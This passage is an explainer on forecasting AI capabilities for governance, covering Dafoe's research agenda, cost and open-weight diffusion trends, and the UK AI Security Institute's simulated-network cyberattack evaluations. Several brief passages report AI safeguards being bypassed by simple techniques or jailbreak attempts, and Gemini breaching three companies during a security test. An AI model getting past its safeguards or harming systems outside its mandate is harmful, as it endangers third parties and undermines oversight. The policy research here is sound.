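# Forecasting AI capabilities for governance: new threats, new tools and shifting attention

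## What governance researchers want from capability forecasts

Forecasting AI capabilities for governance means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when, so that policymakers have time to prepare. A typical question is how likely AI systems are to find weaknesses in software cheaply, reliably and more skilfully than human experts. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours posed it when it was still a question about the future. Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, a guide to research topics for students, reprints it with two related questions: which indicators would show that the change was coming, and what could governments and others do to prevent it or soften its effects? They need the forecast and the indicators first if they are to act in time.

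AI governance is the study of how humanity can best manage the arrival of advanced AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, includes political, economic, military and ethical questions in the field and distinguishes it from AI safety. Safety researchers work on how to build a system that behaves well, while governance researchers work on the institutions around the system: who builds and uses it, with what goals and incentives, and under what rules.

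Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances, so a rule for them will soon apply to abilities that its drafters never saw. This is why governance researchers want capability forecasts, which are predictions of when AI systems will be able to do a specified thing, ideally with probabilities. For example, a forecast might give a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system can take over a well-defended company network without human help. Near-term forecasts cover about the next three years at most, which is soon enough to affect decisions that people are making now. This cutoff is a convention, and Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, set it at two years and called anything beyond five years long-term.

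### Forecasting as part of the technical landscape

Dafoe divided AI governance research into three areas and compared them to parts of building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what is physically possible, which for a builder depends on trends in the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers competing motives, like those of a city's developers, residents and businesses. "Ideal governance" is the master plan these groups might agree on if they could cooperate. Forecasting belongs to the technical landscape, along with measuring progress, mapping which capabilities could emerge and in what order, and working out how hard it is to make AI safe.

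Dafoe calls this area a foundation for the other two. For example, suppose several countries want a treaty that lets outsiders inspect their AI systems. The treaty could work only if inspectors can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, which is a technical question. Diplomats who wrongly assume that inspectors can do this will negotiate for a treaty that nobody can verify.

The agenda also describes a scenario in which a leading AI laboratory concludes, a year from now, that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. The fields might include cyber-operations, persuasion, lie detection or AI research itself. Everyone in the scenario already has a rough date, but they lack forecasts of which capability will come first, how it will work, and whether several small advances will combine into a large one. Dafoe describes the governance problem as preparing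 for this situation and others with similar stakes.

All of this assumes that capabilities arrive separately. Dafoe concedes that if most of them came in a single burst, research on their order would be largely wasted. He says this could happen if one basic ability unlocked many tasks, if AI systems sped up AI research, or if a missing ingredient suddenly became available. He illustrates the last case with a toy formula, f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), in which progress equals the scarcest of three inputs. When Y and Z are at 1 and X is at 0, the result is 0. If X then rises to 1, the result jumps to 1, although someone watching only the results would have seen a flat line until then. But technology has usually advanced gradually and unevenly. If AI does the same, some transformative capabilities will come long before others, and it would be useful to know which.

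### Strategic properties

The strategic landscape consists of what actors can do to each other, what they would spend or lose by doing it, and what they believe about both. A new capability matters to governance when it changes this landscape. Dafoe's agenda lists a technology's strategic properties, the features that might give it this effect.

The most familiar is the balance between offence and defence. Dafoe calls a technology defence-biased if, for a given goal, attacking takes relatively more resources than defending, and he expects such technology to make a world of several rival powers more stable. Predicting the bias is hard even for specialists. The AI researcher Yann LeCun suggested that narrow defensive systems would beat general AI because they specialise. Dafoe points out that, by the same logic, narrow offensive systems should beat general AI too, so specialisation alone does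 not determine whether attackers or defenders gain. He adds a separate category, destruction-biased technology, which makes it easy to destroy something valuable but perhaps hard to seize it.

A technology can also give an advantage to whoever develops or uses it first. Governments and companies then have a reason to hurry, and they tend to do less safety work when they hurry. At the extreme, the leader might gain what Dafoe, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to achieve complete world domination.

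Governance researchers also want to know whether a capability centralises power or spreads it. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe observed that many authoritarian governments fell because soldiers would not fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons with no humans in their chain of command would remove that check. They could shift power towards a ruler even if they were no better than soldiers in any other way.

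Beliefs about AI also matter because they can do damage on their own. Dafoe's example is Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin made it off the cuff while commenting on students' science projects at a televised event, but news media and security analysts around the world seized on it. A government that thinks AI has little military value must still worry if its rival thinks otherwise, since the rival may take risks because of that belief. A forecast can also feed a race if it leads enough people to believe that one is under way.

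### Threats, tools and attention

Governance researchers want capability forecasts to help them anticipate which new threats and new tools for governing will emerge, and when AI will gain or lose the attention of governments, companies and the public.

One possible threat is to missile submarines, which countries rely on to strike back after a nuclear attack because an enemy cannot find them all. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that AI analysis of satellite images and undersea sensor data might reveal where most of them are, which could make the nuclear balance much less stable.

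As for tools, Dafoe's agenda raises the possibility that AI and cheap sensors could monitor whether countries keep an agreement, while cryptography protects the sensitive information of those under inspection. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* also lists AI's effects on the instruments of law and governance among the things researchers need to understand. Forecasting new governance tools is easy to overlook because most discussion of forecasts is about danger.

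Dafoe's own career shows how a new capability can shift attention. For years he told friends not to worry about AI yet, because machines still played the board game Go worse than people. In 2016 DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, which overturned this assumption. Dafoe had planned to work on AI once he had tenure, but he decided that he could not wait and contacted Bostrom in Oxford. In his agenda, Dafoe calls similar shifts in the attention of nations "AI Sputnik" moments.

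These uses call for different forecasts. AlphaGo could not hurt anyone and was no use to regulators, yet it changed what Dafoe did with his career. A list of dangerous capabilities would have left it out. To predict this kind of effect, a forecaster also has to know which achievements people treat as markers of progress and whether they will hear about them.

Threats and tools also differ in the consequences of a wrong forecast. Someone worried about submarines wants to know the earliest plausible date on which any hostile state could find them, and a 10 per cent chance within three years may be reason enough to act. Someone who hopes to verify a treaty with AI wants to know when the system will work dependably, at an affordable price, in the hands of inspectors whom both sides trust, so a 10 per cent chance is nearly worthless to them. A single median date for "AI surveillance" would mislead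 both readers. If the forecast of a threat is too early, the usual result is some wasted preparation, but if the forecast of a tool is too early, governments may sign an agreement that they cannot check.

### Why the year of human-level AI is a different question

Much public forecasting instead tries to predict the year in which AI will match or surpass people across the board, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In November 2026, for example, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities, may arrive as soon as the following year.

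Forecast years are easy to misread. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, the best-known recent example, explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would come. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. Forecasts also depend on how the target is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

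Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of general intelligence could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion. This is the main difficulty with forecasting AGI, and a better definition would not remove it. They therefore propose asking how to prepare for a range of possible AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Their model is military planning, in which defence planners prepare for plausible, consequential and demanding contingencies, such as a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how probable they are. RAND's reviewers recommend that governments treat AI forecasts in the same way, with observable triggers for revising the plans.

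They also explain why officials have made so little use of forecasts. A minister who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance still knows almost nothing about whether a given policy would change that chance. A conditional forecast is more useful because it estimates one thing on the assumption that another happens, such as how likely the event is if the policy goes ahead and how likely it is if the policy does not. Even then, two people can accept the same numbers and choose differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently or face different constraints.

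The review deserves some caution as evidence. Language models drafted most of its prose, with humans directing the work and checking the citations, and it synthesises existing work without adding new data. But its central proposal is an argument about planning that readers can judge on its merits, and others have reached a similar position. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) starts from the premise that public institutions cannot rely on any single forecast, and calls for arrangements that would stay usable whether progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up considerably. It recommends that institutions monitor capabilities to notice when new kinds of harm, dependency or delegation become plausible.

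Dates still matter. When RAND's reviewers wrote, some credible forecasters, including heads of leading laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. The reviewers accept that much of the preparation they recommend would then have to happen in a fraction of the time, or would come too late. Preparing for a range of futures makes sense only if the range includes these short timelines, and recent experience makes them harder to dismiss. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back over 18 months and found that the public, AI experts and forecasters with strong records had all expected less progress than occurred.

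### Which forecasts are worth making

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi technique to ask a panel of forecasters four open questions about what their field should study and how. In this technique, experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. The organisers invited 32 people with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part: five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. Four facilitators merged the answers into lists of research questions and methods, and 12 of the 15 participants then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

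| Research question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How best to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which questions and targets matter for near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| How to apply forecasts to identifying and reducing risks | 4.04 | 2.88 |
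| What the implications of timelines are | 3.68 | 3.14 |
| *Average of all questions* | *3.83* | *3.35* |

Near-term decisions scored well above timelines, which are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. The organisers suspected that timelines lose much of their value because they predict abstract, poorly defined things. The panel considered long-term forecasting important but the least feasible item on the list. Among methods, hybrids of statistics and human judgement scored highest for importance (4.52), ahead of setting clear forecasting targets (4.29) and extrapolating trends (4.07). Forecasting tournaments scored only 2.99.

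These numbers are weak evidence. Participants could skip items, so only seven to eleven people scored the importance of each question, except for hybrid methods, which only six scored. People who build forecasting platforms were probably overrepresented. The organisers also made a copying error that left the most basic question, about which forecasting targets are most important, off the scoring sheet.

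Dafoe had already suggested how to choose forecasting targets. In his account, a good target bears on something important, such as a security capability or a step that would speed up AI research. It is worded clearly enough that judges will not later argue about whether it has happened. Success at forecasting it in the short run should be some evidence of skill in the long run, and a set of targets should cover different routes to the outcome without repeating one another.

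He also wants targets to be accurate indicators, which he expresses as two probabilities. Let E be the important event, or its near approach, and Y the reaching of the target. P(Y | E) should be close to 1, so that the target gives warning when the event is near, and P(not Y | not E) should be close to 1, so that there are few false alarms. For rare events, both must be very close to 1. Suppose that both are 95 per cent and that P(E) is 5 per cent. True alarms then occur in 4.75 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.05) and false alarms in another 4.75 per cent (0.05 × 0.95), so an official should expect only half of all alarms to be true.

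Dafoe's remaining criterion favours targets with odds near even, because forecasters learn most from these and very little when something they gave a 1 per cent chance does not happen. But many of the threats that worry governments are improbable in any one year. Forecasters can partly address this by predicting steps towards a threat, such as whether an AI system will complete one stage of a cyberattack unaided by a certain date. The odds of such steps are closer to even, and the answer comes soon enough to learn from.

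## What it means for a capability to arrive

A forecast that looks clear can still leave open what counts as the event. The earlier example was an AI system that can take over a well-defended company network without human help by the end of 2028. A judge could reasonably date this to when a system first succeeds in its developer's laboratory, when one first succeeds almost every time, when the public can use such a system, when a run becomes cheap, or when anyone can download a model that does it. These dates can be months or years apart, and different people gain the capability on each.

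Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI to a similar confusion, in which some forecasters predict technical capability, others its use in practice, and others the transformation of society. This helps explain why respondents to the survey they cite expected the full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform humans at every task. Full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, which may take much longer than inventing them.

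### Five stages and who gains at each

| Stage | Who gains the capability |
|---|---|
| First success in a laboratory | The developer, at least occasionally |
| Reliable success | The developer, which can now depend on it |
| Public release | Customers, within limits that the developer sets |
| Low cost | Small organisations and individuals, while richer users can repeat the task thousands of times |
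| Open-weight availability | Anyone with suitable hardware, without enforceable limits |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The stages can come in a different order, since some developers publish a model's weights as soon as they announce it. Theft of the weights can also skip several stages. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

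The date given for a first success is the date somebody noticed it. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, uses lying as an example. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the testers know it can lie, but if it never lies, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Some abilities are therefore discovered only after release, when millions of users try things the developer never thought of. A laboratory with a large budget may also see a success that ordinary users cannot yet afford to reproduce, since reasoning models do better on many tasks when users pay for them to think longer, as a speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out.

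Reliability sometimes follows the first success very quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models took over its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Treaty inspectors have to wait for reliability, but an attacker who fails nine times out of ten can try again, provided that failed attempts use few resources and do not raise the alarm. For some threats, the date of the first success is therefore close to the date that matters.

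After a public release, most customers reach the model through the developer's servers, so the developer can charge them, monitor what they do, block some requests and ban people who misuse the service. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its test, so its results describe what the models can do, which is more than the public can do with them. Open-weight release removes these controls permanently, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

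### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain why capabilities spread from a few developers to many. In their model, money buys computation and computation buys performance. Let *i* be what a developer spends on computation for training, *f_h* the amount of computation that a given sum buys, and *f_a* the performance that algorithms get out of that computation. Performance is then

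p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, including for the biggest spenders. Pilz and colleagues took both effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which describes what happens as training requires less data.

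The historical figures fit the model well. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation required about every nine months. Together, these two trends would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year.

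Suppose a model gains some "Capability X" when its performance passes a certain level. The companies that spend the most on training reach that level first. Firms with moderate budgets follow, and eventually individuals do too, but by then the leaders have better models. This is partly reassuring for governance, because most dangerous capabilities should first appear at a few large companies that a government can identify and inspect. Those companies may also use their newer models to defend against attackers who have only just acquired the older capability.

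The lead shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders can barely improve while everyone else catches up. If a dangerous capability reaches such a ceiling, defenders can no longer count on having a better model, and safety depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. Even a large lead may not always help. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model might fail to find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

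The basic model doesn't account for changes in spending or for people using models that others have trained. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers, which widened their lead. Open-weight releases narrow that lead, because anyone who downloads a trained model pays only to run it. For most would-be users in 2026, the price of running a model therefore matters more than the price of training one.

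### How quickly the price of a capability falls

The research group Epoch AI has measured how fast this running cost is falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents.

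Within that average, prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors appear. This matters for dating a capability, because most of the gap between "possible" and "cheap" may close in the first year.

Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI itself had earlier found annual falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Thirteen-fold is a reasonable central estimate, but the rate varies too much for a forecaster to treat it as a constant.

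In a controlled test, an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The table shows how the price of a task that costs $1,000 today would change under different assumptions.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, falling 13-fold a year | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |
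| 10,000 runs, falling 13-fold a year | $10 million | $770,000 | $59,000 |
| One run, falling 4.7-fold a year | $1,000 | $213 | $45 |
| One run that includes $300 of human work, with the rest falling 13-fold a year | $1,000 | $354 | $304 |

When a run costs $1,000, a company, a criminal group or a determined individual can pay for one, but only a state or a large firm can pay for 10,000. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a run costs about $77 after one year, so a student can afford one and a well-funded criminal group can afford 10,000. After two years, a run costs about $6, and a small business can pay for 10,000. Many people could afford a single run from the start, so the largest change is in who can afford 10,000.

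The table's last row shows one reason a benchmark rate may not carry over to a real task. Unlike a benchmark question, which comes with an answer key, real work often needs retries, extra software and a person to check the result. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article predicted that the price of finished, trustworthy work would fall much more slowly than the price of a test score. Another pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in price. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

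A harder problem is that a model with a high score may still be unable to do the job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether the models could replace its staff, and concluded "not yet". According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six models it reported on in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its general capability index. Forecasters cannot extrapolate the price of a task that no model can do acceptably at any price.

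### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers usually measure the open-weight lag by counting the days since a closed model first reached a new open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. Between releases the lag grows by one day each day, so a single measurement depends heavily on its date.

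The average lag is steadier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been about four months behind on its general index since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

The lag also varies by field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A general index can therefore give a date that is several months too early for a specific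 threat.

A capability often becomes cheap at the same time as it becomes available in an open-weight model. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later and performed about as well on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. But not everyone who can download a model can run it at home. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind the frontier, which gives a rough estimate of when private individuals will be able to run a new capability themselves.

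Extrapolating the lag itself can mislead. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and predicted, half jokingly, that the gap would close on that date. He also showed that the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When the day came, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index, so the flat average was the better guide. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models, which is a reason to distrust long trends on any fixed set of tests.

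### Dating a model that its developer withheld

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch's cyber index ranks GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model.

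Whether the capability arrived in April or September depends on the actor. Anthropic and the defenders it chose had it by April at the latest, but criminals without access to a restricted model had to wait for a model like GLM-5.3. A forecasting question about "any AI system" would have resolved in April, and one about "a model that anyone can use without effective safeguards" some months later. Someone studying the balance of power between AI companies and governments needs the April date, while someone preparing hospitals for a wave of attacks needs the later one. A forecasting question should therefore name the actor as well as the task.

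When a developer withholds a model, the earliest date also depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. Raschka's method counts only publicly available models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If they did, the true delay between a first success and open availability is longer than the published lag, but outsiders benefit from the extra time only if somebody tells them. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and in this case they could use it because Anthropic announced the model and shared it.

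### Whether the order of arrival is worth forecasting

Dafoe wants researchers to ask which transformative capabilities will come first. The case for doing so depends on four premises:

1. Important capabilities arrive at different times.
2. The gaps between them are longer than the lead time of at least one useful measure, meaning the time from the decision to take it until it works.
3. The best measure depends on which capability comes first.
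4. Forecasters can predict the order better than by guessing, and early enough to matter.

Dafoe himself raises the objection that capabilities might not arrive separately, since most could come in a single burst. So far progress has been very uneven. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went within six months from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs. Scores on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. American adults now identify images from recent AI models only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Yet in the same autumn the best models still could not do the work of Epoch's employees. Two years of very fast progress have not produced a single burst, though one could still come later, especially if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

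Capabilities in the same field arrive closer together than those in different fields. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A forecaster who had ranked ten steps of a cyberattack by difficulty might have seen AI become able to do several of them at once, with no time to respond in between. It is probably more useful to predict, for example, whether AI will be able to carry out cyberattacks before it can dependably verify treaties than to rank the stages of an attack.

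Whether the gaps are long enough depends on the policy measure. Five months is too short for most legislation, but it was long enough for defenders with early access to find thousands of software flaws. Knowing the order in which capabilities arrive is most clearly useful in cybersecurity. If AI systems learn to attack software before they can reliably repair it, giving defenders a head start makes sense, and if repair comes first, governments mainly need to get the repair tools into wide use. Knowing the order might help less in biology, because even a better model may not be able to undo what a weaker one has designed.

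The premise about forecasting skill has the least support. Progress can be uneven without being predictable, and CFG warns that one model's abilities are an unreliable guide to those of its larger successor. The order in which actors gain a capability is much easier to predict. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, while Chinese models have lagged by four to 14 months, or seven on average. Open-weight models have also lagged closed ones.

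This second kind of order would hold even if many capabilities arrived at once. If 20 new capabilities appeared in one model tomorrow, its developer would still have them before its customers did, and people who rely on open weights would probably get them later still. The jumps of spring 2026 were a small test of this. In July, AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would match them on the usual schedule. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held. On three new simulated networks, an open-weight model from November performed about as well as a closed model from June.

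In a burst, however, each month of delay would matter more. If four months brought as much progress as two years do now, a country or company four months behind would be as far behind as one that trails by two years today. The lag might also grow because, in a possibility Pilz and colleagues raise, the leaders could use their models to improve their own chips and algorithms. Someone who expects a burst therefore has less reason to rank capabilities and more reason to ask who will control the leading model during its first few months.

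## How a new capability becomes a new threat

A threat combines a capability with an actor who might use it, a motive, access to a system that has the capability, and a target with weak defences, so capability forecasts cover only part of a threat. A company that controls the leading model, for example, does not threaten anyone just by having it.

| Part of a threat | What someone has to estimate | Does a capability forecast cover it? |
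|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether an AI system can do the task, how reliably and at what cost | Yes |
| Access | Who can use such a system without effective safeguards | Partly, if it includes prices and the open-weight lag |
| Actor | Which people, groups or states could put it to use | No |
| Motive | Whether they would gain more from it than from what they already do | No |
| Weak defence | Whether the target will still be vulnerable by then | No |

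Suppose an official wants to estimate the chance that a known criminal group will use AI to shut down a hospital's network next year. In this invented example, there is a 95 per cent chance that a capable system will exist. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that the group can get it without effective safeguards, then a 30 per cent chance that the group prefers this hospital to other targets, and then a 40 per cent chance that the hospital's defences fail. Multiplying these gives about 7 per cent (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.068). The result would still be about 7 per cent if the capability were certain to exist, but it would rise to about 10 per cent if the chance of access were 90 per cent instead of 60. Once a capability is nearly certain to arrive, better forecasts of access and defence are more useful than a better forecast of the capability.

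An AI system can be a threat even when nobody intends harm. In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test, though nobody involved wanted to harm them. But most of the available evidence is about people who might use AI to attack, and the best of it comes from cybersecurity.

### AISI's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' cyber skills since 2023 and has repeatedly had to make its tests harder. It began by questioning models in chat, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

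Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over on its own. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network with about 20 computers. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

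| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs | Median cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | – |
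| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429, 42.6 hours |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168, 15.4 hours |

Cooling Tower is a second network, built around technology that controls physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed there at first, but a later version of the same model, which Anthropic gave AISI without launching a new product, succeeded. Anyone who forecasts capabilities by predicting release dates would miss a jump like this.

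Both networks were easy targets in some respects. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy is a cyber test that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier test networks, but it didn't plant one in Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original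 security research during the test, which AISI had not seen before on its test networks.

The test conditions limit what these results mean for a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, although they had no login details.
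- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in.
- The models had no internet access.

AISI considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

The missing security team may be the most important of these conditions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model's average success rate in simulated network attacks was 100 per cent, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at evasion, the skill that a live network with alert staff would test, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and the older model 51 per cent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI's result looks stronger, perhaps because of the foothold or because the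 two organisations mean different things by "hardened".

AI companies use results like these to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which they judge that a risk has changed. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models this rating, and AISI says its tests support the rating for the two Astra models.

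The rating describes the models without their safeguards, so it is a poor guide to who can use the capability. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cyber requests, and offers a more permissive version only to security professionals it has approved. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still worked, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk.

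### What forecasters expected

The closest thing to a published forecast of these dates is a trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), uses an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

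By a rough calculation, both trends were far too slow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes, which five doublings would raise to about eight and a half hours. Those doublings would take 40 months at the November rate, until early 2029, and until about September 2027 at the February rate. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI rated at more than eight hours.

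This calculation starts too low, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time. But even from a starting point twice as high, the faster trend reaches the same level only in April 2027, a year late. AISI also said that its curve was not a prediction, and that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

The jump also left AISI's tests too easy to measure the models' full abilities. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task so that results stay comparable, and without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

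The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to Thesis9, the institute repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. These are a few misses by one organisation, but AISI underestimated the models each time despite having better access to unreleased models than almost any other forecaster.

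### Why attacks have grown more slowly than discovered flaws

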